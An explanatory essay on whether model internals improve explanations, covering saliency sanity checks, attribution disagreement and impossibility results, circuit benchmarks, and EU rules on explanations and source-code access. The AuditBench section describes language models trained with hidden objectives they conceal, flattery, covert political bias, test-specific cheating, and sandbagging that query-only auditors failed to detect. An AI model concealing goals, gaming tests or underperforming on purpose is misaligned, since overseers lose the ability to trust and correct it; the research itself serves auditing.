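An explanation calculated from a model's parameters is not necessarily more faithful than one based on queries. Researchers have tested explanations by damaging a model to see whether its explanations change, comparing several methods on the same output, building models whose workings they know in advance, and hiding a behaviour in a model for investigators to find. In these tests, access to the internals allowed more kinds of explanation but did not reliably improve the explanations.

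### Scrambling the parameters

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do by replacing a network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. At each stage they drew new maps and measured how closely these resembled the originals. A map that stays the same once every layer has been randomised cannot be explaining what the network learned.

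Plain gradients pass this test on the loan model. For the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, the gradient is +2 for income and −5 for debt. Replacing the first two multipliers, 2 and −3, with random values of −1 and 4 changes the gradient to −1 for income and +5 for debt.

For networks that classify images, the results depended on the method.

| Method | Effect of scrambling the parameters |
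|---|---|
| Plain gradients | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM (gradients at the last image-processing layer) | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the two previous methods combined) | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | The signs changed, but the object's outline was still visible |

Guided backpropagation works like ordinary backpropagation but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. The method requires the model's parameters, yet its maps hardly depended on them. Adebayo and his co-authors found that the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map could easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

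Integrated gradients keep the outline for a different reason. An input that equals its reference value always gets a share of 0. If the reference is a black image, a white digit on a black background therefore remains recognisable whatever the model's parameters are.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, while the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially.

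Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A program that printed the loan model's first multiplier as the "explanation" for every applicant would pass, because scrambling the parameters changes that multiplier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless treats low similarity between its maps before and after scrambling as a sign that they highlight the parts of an image that the model uses.

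Failing the test is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. The researchers made images with more than one object and trained separate networks to recognise different objects in them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients. In an image with only one object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight the same thing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to scrambling, which is closer to the original result.

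### Disagreement about the same output

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to the same outputs. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, need only queries to the model. The other four use its gradients: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input.

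The researchers first asked 25 data scientists what they counted as a disagreement between explanations. Most compared the top inputs, their order and their signs, and nearly all said that the sizes of the numbers were not comparable between methods. The strictest measure based on these answers is the share of top inputs that have the same position and sign in both explanations. For the loan applicant, plain gradients give −5 for debt and +2 for income. Integrated gradients, using the reference applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, give +4.33 for debt and +2.67 for income. Both methods rank debt first and income second, but only income has the same sign in both, so the agreement is 0.5.

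On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this measure for the top 11 words. On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk levels from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes had negative rank correlations, which means one method tended to rank highly the inputs that the other ranked low. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. The first pair scored patches of the image and the second scored single pixels, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

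The four gradient methods use the same access to the model, but they did not all agree. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The other two multiply that response by the input or by the input's distance from a reference. At least some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things.

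This is a problem when people treat the methods as interchangeable. Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had come across disagreements in their work. In 86 per cent of the responses to a follow-up study, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

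Explanations can also conflict because the model has changed. Suppose income and debt are so closely correlated among past borrowers that one training run produces a model that relies mostly on income, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies mostly on debt. A faithful ranking of the inputs must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, but a ranking that stays stable when the lender retrains must be the same for both. No ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves income and debt unranked relative to each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result. Seeing one model's parameters does not resolve the conflict, which is between that model and others the lender could equally well have trained.

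### A theorem about attributions

An applicant who reads that debt contributed −7 points to the score will probably conclude that owing less would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. To see why, imagine a rival lender with this formula:

s = 2·x1 − 12·x2 + 17·max(0, x2 − 2) + 10

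| | Original lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's score (income 4, debt 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Applicant's score (income 5, debt 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Share for income | +2 | +2 |
| Share for debt | −7 | −7 |
| Applicant's score with a debt of 2.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Applicant's score with a debt of 3.2 | 0 | 2 |

The original lender would approve the loan if the applicant owed 2,000 less, and the rival would approve it if the applicant owed 2,000 more. The attributions are the same, so nobody can tell from them whether a lender would approve the loan for a smaller debt or a larger one.

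The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the shares add up to the change from the reference output. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share must be what its function would receive alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both.

There are also two assumptions about the setting:

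- The reference lies outside the range of inputs that the question is about. In the example, the question concerns debts between 2.8 and 3.2, and the reference debt is 1. If the reference is a group of cases, some of them must lie outside the range.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

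The proof generalises the method used to construct the rival lender. Completeness makes debt's share depend on the model's output at the reference. So for any behaviour near the applicant, one can always change the model somewhere between the applicant and the reference to give debt any chosen share, without changing that behaviour. Two models can therefore respond to debt in opposite ways near the applicant and still have identical attributions.

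Now suppose someone uses a rule to decide from an attribution whether the score rises or falls with debt. Let p be the success rate that the rule can guarantee for every model in which the score rises, and q the rate it can guarantee for every model in which it falls. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than a coin.

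The proof does not depend on how the shares are calculated, so it applies to both KernelSHAP, which uses queries, and integrated gradients. Access to the parameters can remove the sampling error, but the original lender and the rival would still have the same shares.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. The gradient for debt is −5 at the original lender and +5 at the rival, which is the difference the applicant needs to know. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that gradients can always reveal whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. But gradients can mislead about larger changes, as with the applicant whose gradient for income is 0 because their debt is larger than their income.

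The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on real models. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if changing the input made much difference. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, although LIME only needs to query the model. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the test was harsh because each input was a single pixel, and one pixel rarely matters much.

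The share of −7 is still correct as a comparison with the reference applicant. In a model that is just a weighted sum, such a share also shows which way to change an input, but it is a mistake to use it for that purpose in a complicated model.

### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. For example, the refused applicant can try a debt of 2.8 at both lenders and see that the results differ.

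They also work out how many queries it takes to check whether an input matters within a given range. The analyst tries n random values of the input and concludes that it matters if any of them changes the output by more than ε. This procedure never reports an effect that is not there. Its guaranteed chance of detecting a real one is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest input change considered, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. Suppose L is 1 and the analyst wants to know whether changes of up to 5 per cent in an input can alter the output by more than 1 per cent. The fraction 2ε/(L·δ) is then 0.4, so five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

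The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. In the researchers' example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. A computer can easily run many models 20,000 times, but the method would be impractical for thousands of pixels at once. It also requires a value for L, which is not always easy to find for a large network.

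### Networks with a known program

Explanations of an ordinary network are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct one. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a human-written program into the parameters of a transformer, so researchers can compare an explanation of the transformer with the program, much as Jonas and Kording compared their analyses with the known design of a microprocessor.

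Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a second network to recover the program from the parameters. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the originals. This is impressive from parameters alone, but the task was unusually easy because most of the parameters in a Tracr network are zero and the decompiler could learn from a large collection of networks paired with their programs. No such collection exists for networks that learn from ordinary data.

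Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a more realistic test made of 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program internally. The training had two main parts. First, they copied an activation from one input's run into another's, made the matching change in the program, and penalised the network if the two results differed. Second, they copied activations in parts of the network that should have no role, and penalised any change in the output. The resulting parameters look much like those of an ordinary trained network.

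The team then tested five methods for finding a circuit, the parts of a network that carry out a task and the links between them. A slow method that intervenes on the links did best overall. A faster method that estimates the same effects with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it, while a version with plain gradients did poorly. The networks are tiny, and each performs only one task. The answer key is also somewhat doubtful, because setting activations to zero showed that some parts outside the intended circuits still affected the output.

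*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, uses a network of this kind trained to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". It scores each method by the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen link in the true circuit above a randomly chosen link outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

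| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Estimated effects, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 |
| Estimated effects, plain gradients | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Similarity between one part's output and the next part's input | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact effect of changing each link separately | 0.28 |

A score of 0.81 means that true links usually rank above false ones, not that the method recovered 81 per cent of the program. A researcher who keeps only the top links will still miss some true ones and include some false ones. Even a perfect list of links would not explain what each part computes.

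The method with the most exact measurements scored lowest. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that changing one link at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together. Leave-one-out tests on prompts share this second weakness.

The correct circuit is not known for ordinary language models, so the benchmark checks whether a proposed circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour when the rest of the network receives activations from a different input. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and random circuits score about 0.7, the best methods scored 0.03 or less on the sentence task. On difficult science questions, the best score for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 0.18. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report modest improvements in a later competition,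 partly achieved by combining several methods. The entrants reported no results for the network with the known circuit, so it is unclear whether the new methods recover more of the real circuit or only reproduce behaviour better.

The benchmark also tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular idea, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Suppose a researcher takes the activations that a method identifies as the carry and copies them from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into a run on 17 + 25. If the method has found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method, which trains on examples of the idea, produced the expected answer in 65 per cent of cases at the best layer of the Llama model. In the other cases, the method may have failed, or the model may not carry digits the way people learn to at school, just as Claude did not when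 it added 36 and 59.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features much like those in circuit tracing, did no better than the model's original neurons, and did somewhat worse on the carry (55 per cent at the best layer, against 58 per cent for the neurons). The features may be easier for people to read, but on this evidence they are no better at isolating what the model uses.

### Searching for a hidden objective

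The most direct way to measure the value of access is to give it to some investigators and not others. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams with different access to work out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. People can therefore uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in the teams' skill or luck.

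Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. In that exercise, investigators who could only query the models could not identify which ones were sandbagging.

Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer cannot search for it again. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Each copy learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and had either weaker or stronger training against confessing to it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

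The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | Queries | 58.0% |
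| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Queries | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper | Queries | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Queries | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Internals | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. The three best tools all used queries, although these allow more control over the input than an ordinary chat window does.

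Tools that used the models' internals helped with only some models. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training. Query tools also helped little with the hardest group, the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, where no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

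The comparison may favour the query tools in two ways. First, many of the models had learned from documents, so asking them to continue plain text was a good way to bring out what those documents contained. With a helper, this method succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on these models. Second, most of the tools for reading activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the agent could give the helper hints about what to look for. However, training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces in its activations, and this should have made the internal tools' job easier.

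*AuditBench* predates the Jacobian lens, so its results may not hold for newer tools. It also tests whether an investigator can discover a general tendency, not whether anyone can explain a single output.

### Finding evidence and using it

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In models that had learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, because it saw features for regulation and for criticism of government and then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The internals contained useful evidence, but two of the query tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

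None of the internal tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the helper, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

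In other cases, the agent had the evidence but did not use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Changing a model's activations to make it more "honest" also wasted the agent's time, because the model often confessed to faults it did not have.

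Agents also misused query tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without a helper, they never tried it. In another case, summaries of earlier conversations directly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool can reveal and what an investigator achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". They expect the way researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. A low success rate in *AuditBench* is therefore weak evidence that a model's internals lack the answer, and better evidence of what one fairly small AI model could do with the tools it had in early 2026.

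## Is disclosing the code enough for the person affected or for an auditor?

People ask for a model's code for different reasons. Someone who was refused a loan wants to understand the decision and perhaps overturn it. An auditor or regulator wants to know whether the system breaks a rule or treats some people badly. European Union law gives loan applicants a right to an explanation but not to the code, and lets regulators demand the code only in limited circumstances.

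### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading judgment on the right to an explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile operator refused a customer, referred to as CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company replied that, because of trade secrets, it did not have to tell her more than it already had. Its earlier disclosures included a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The company still provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was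 responsible for enforcing the ruling, accepted this. CK went to court again.

The second court noticed a worse problem. The information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had processed
- the mathematical formula behind the score
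- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires.

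### What the explanation must contain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. An earlier CJEU ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, established that a credit score can itself be such a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score counts as one if a third party, such as the phone operator, "draws strongly" on it.

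In CK's case, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the company must provide it even if its calculations are complex.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own. The CJEU reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. A file of parameters would presumably fail this test, as would the page of "Because" conditions that Lavigne's website prints for the Rotterdam model.

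Under the judgment, the national court could also find it enough, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A lender could tell the applicant in the loan example that it used an income of 50,000 and a debt of 30,000, and that it would have approved the loan with an income of 55,000 or a debt of 28,000. The lender should list the data it used as well as the changes, because a counterfactual that mentions only debt does not tell the applicant that income mattered too. The lender can work this out by querying its own model, and the applicant does not need to see the code.

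The CJEU did not require counterfactuals or say that formulas are useless. It left the national court to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough. The loan formula is short enough for many applicants to follow, and a lawyer or consumer group helping someone like CK might learn more from a formula than from a summary.

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Dun & Bradstreet's secrecy argument succeeded only in part. A company that believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

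The Vienna court had also asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can check its accuracy. The CJEU did not require this, and its answer does not include the expert's list of other people's scores. But it said CK could use a separate part of the GDPR to check her personal data and obtain the credit profile itself. If the actual assessment differed from the result she was given, the company would have to explain the difference. An authority that receives the confidential material can compare it with the explanation, but the person affected has to rely on the authority to do this well.

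### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. The current text, *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as a credit-scoring system. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

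Article 86 could cover a decision by a loan officer who looks at a score first, because it is not limited to decisions that rely solely on automated processing. The organisation that uses the system has the duty to explain. A bank that bought its scoring model might have only query access to it, but that is enough to find and check a counterfactual. The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it will mainly fill gaps in the GDPR.

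*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC thinks an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. The argument is plausible because both rights help people challenge decisions. But Article 86 refers to the system's role and the decision's main elements, not to the "logic involved", and a court could read it more narrowly. BEUC wants official guidelines because it fears the right will otherwise become a formality.

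It is unclear when people can start to use this right. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general date of application remained August 2026 after lawmakers amended the Act in July. The amendments did not change Article 86, so this date appears to apply to it. However, the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little or no practical effect before then.

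If a system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender could keep using an old scoring model indefinitely without complying, as long as it makes no significant design changes. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, who calls this "a loophole". The GDPR already applies to both old and new systems, so for now it better protects people refused by an automated decision.

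### When regulators can demand source code

For high-risk systems, the AI Act treats source code as a last resort. Article 74, which appears with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need these for their work. To see the source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

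1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests and checks that are possible with the company's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

This order makes sense for learned models, because the data often reveal more than the code, as Narayanan argued about Twitter. But Article 74 does not mention learned parameters. If "source code" means only the text that programmers write, an authority investigating the lender would see the names of the multipliers but not their values, 2, 3 and 10. For Annex III systems, the requirements in the first condition do not apply until December 2027, so authorities will have little reason to use this power before then.

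The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the same powers over certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can also order companies to provide access to these systems and explain them, which may be a better way to obtain the parameters than requesting source code.

Article 92 covers general-purpose models themselves, such as the language models behind chatbots. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the company complies with the Act, if the documents and information it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. For either purpose, the Commission can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". The Commission must give its reasons, and the AI Office can choose to hold talks with the company first. Article 92 does not require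 the AI Office to show that queries have failed before it asks for code, so the threshold is lower than in Article 74.

Officials who receive source code must keep it confidential, and they must delete data they no longer need. An applicant who is refused a loan therefore cannot expect to obtain the lender's code through a regulator.

### Why code may be neither necessary nor sufficient

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an organisation to account. Disclosure is often insufficient because even experts cannot always tell from a program's code what it will do, and tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Readers also cannot tell whether the published program is the one that made the decision, which is still a problem with X's code releases.

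Disclosing even simple, correct code may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues discuss the example of the lottery that the United States uses to allocate some immigrant visas. If the government published a flawless program that picks winners at random, a losing applicant still could not tell whether officials ran it once or kept running it until they liked the result.

Disclosing the code is often unnecessary because people may need to know something narrower. The visa applicant needs to know that officials fixed the rules in advance and applied them to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. An organisation can prove this with cryptography while keeping the rules secret. Secrecy is sometimes justified, for example when a tax authority chooses whom to audit, because people who knew the exact rules could use them to avoid an audit.

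Reading code can still reveal rules that are much harder to establish from outside, such as the extra reach for paying subscribers that Messing found in Twitter's code. Procedural regularity is little evidence that a rule is sensible. A lender that applied the loan formula consistently would still refuse everyone with a debt of 30,000 and an income above 236,250.

### Do auditors need more than queries?

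Casper and colleagues, whose access categories have been adopted in policy documents, argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. With gradients and activations, an auditor can search for failures more effectively and study parts of the system separately. Further training can reveal abilities a model does not normally show. Code, documentation and data help an auditor to examine how the developer built the system and to design better tests.

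Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied to Casper and colleagues in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She called all five limitations of black-box audits that they listed wrong, although she accepted three as true and denied only that they matter.

| Limitation of black-box audits | O'Neil's reply | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| They give no general understanding, so auditors rely on rules of thumb to choose inputs | She uses records of how the system treated real people, and understanding is unattainable anyway | Mostly facts |
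| Auditors cannot study components separately | True, but an audit should find out whether something is wrong, not where | Purpose |
| A system can pass tests despite flawed reasoning | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests | Both |
| Black-box explanations are often unreliable | True, but auditors should look for harm instead of explanations | Mostly purpose |
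| They give little help with fixing failures | True, but an auditor who also fixes problems has a conflict of interest | Purpose |

More experiments cannot settle the disputes about what an audit is for. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender refuses women more often than men with similar finances can find out from records of past decisions, without knowing how the model reached them. If the regulator also wants to tell the lender what to change, the records may not be enough. O'Neil would leave identifying those changes to someone other than the auditor, while Casper and colleagues count it among the uses of an audit.

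Past records are better evidence of harm than invented cases, which may be unrealistic, as some of the profiles in the Rotterdam experiments were. But records include only situations that have already occurred. If no past applicant earned more than 200,000, even a complete set of the lender's decisions would not reveal the penalty on high incomes, whereas an auditor who had read the code would know to test for it. A language model that has not yet been released has no record of real use.

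The two sides also have different kinds of access in mind. O'Neil works with companies that supply data or follow her instructions, and with regulators that can demand it. An outsider who can only type questions into a chatbot has much less evidence. A lender's records can also show whether approved borrowers repaid, which an outsider cannot learn from queries alone. They cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid, because those people never received the loan.

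O'Neil's claim that reasoning does not matter depends on the tests resembling the conditions the system will face. D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease models, for example, diverged only when the camera changed. According to a reply in the comments under O'Neil's post, all systems need constant monitoring, even those people think they understand, because "things change in weird ways". This is sensible advice for loans, where a lender can reconsider a mistaken refusal, but it is less reassuring when nobody can reverse the failure.

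The experiments on hidden behaviours partly support each side. Query tools did best in *AuditBench*, but queries alone did not reveal the sandbagging models in the earlier exercise.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue every auditor should have at least query access, because it allows meaningful tests while protecting trade secrets and personal data. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they compare an audit to a statistical test. The auditor starts by assuming the company complies with a rule, then asks what evidence would justify rejecting that assumption.

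The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested, as the loan model shows. Suppose the lender says that a higher income never counts against an applicant. Two queries are enough to refute this, because with a debt of 3 an income of 20 scores 31 and an income of 25 scores −9. If the lender says instead that it never used applicants' addresses in training, no number of queries can confirm or refute this, and the auditor needs the training code and data. Testing specific claims avoids a general argument about whether black-box audits are good enough, but someone still has to choose the claims, and that choice depends on the purpose of the audit.

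### Trusting the owner's explanation

Most people receive their explanation from the company that made the decision, and the company usually wants the decision to stand. In CK's case, the information she received pointed to the opposite result. A company can make such an error honestly, for example by using a newer version of the model to produce the explanation, but it can also design explanations to mislead.

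An applicant with query access can catch some errors by entering the figures from a counterfactual and checking the result. Most applicants do not have this access, and a company may refuse it to protect its model. A regulator can inspect the model for them, but not for every rejected application.

### Proofs tied to a committed model

*ExpProof* (2025) describes a way for a company to prove that an explanation comes from a particular model without revealing the model. It uses two cryptographic tools that Kroll and colleagues had recommended for accountability in general. In outline, the lender would use them as follows:

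1. Before making any decisions, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string c = H(w, r), where w stands for the parameters, r is a secret random number, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the parameters from c, and the lender cannot later find different parameters that match it.
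2. When an applicant with data x arrives, the model f_w produces an output y, and an explanation method produces an explanation e. *ExpProof* uses versions of LIME that the researchers adapted to make the proofs cheaper.
3. The lender generates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that the lender knows a w and an r for which H(w, r) = c, f_w(x) = y, and the explanation method applied to f_w at x gives e.
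4. The applicant, or software acting for the applicant, checks the proof against the published commitment.

In the loan example, the applicant would receive the score of 1, LIME's estimate that each extra 10,000 of debt lowers the score by 4.88 points, and a proof that both came from the committed model. The applicant would not learn the multipliers or cut-offs. Such a proof could reduce the conflict between explanation and secrecy in cases like CK's. But the figure −4.88 would probably not meet the CJEU's requirement of an intelligible explanation.

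Generating a proof takes much more computing than generating the explanation itself, because the proof has to cover every query LIME makes to the model. *ExpProof* reports that, for its neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about a minute and a half and checking it took a fraction of a second. This is fast enough for a loan decision. *ExpProof* also tested random forests, which combine many decision trees, but these experiments do not show that the method would be practical for large language models. A counterfactual should take less computing to prove than a LIME explanation, because the lender needs to prove only one further run of the model, such as the run that gives a score of 2 for a debt of 2.8.

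The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. The lender can prove that LIME gives a slope of −4.88 for debt near this applicant, but the true slope is −5. The proof also does not reveal the penalty on high incomes, which LIME does not detect near an income of 5.

The data may also be wrong. If the applicant owes 20,000 but the lender has recorded 30,000, the proof will still be valid, but for the wrong figure. The correct figure would have given a score of 6 and an approval. The applicant can discover this mistake by using the GDPR right to see the recorded data.

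The proof also does not show that the model is fair or lawful, or that the lender uses the same model for everyone. Applicants can check that the model is the same only if the lender publishes a single commitment for all of them. *ExpProof* cites separate research on proving how a company trained a confidential model and how accurate the model is. A lender could combine several such proofs, but a court would still have to decide whether the law allows the lender to refuse someone for the reasons the proofs establish.
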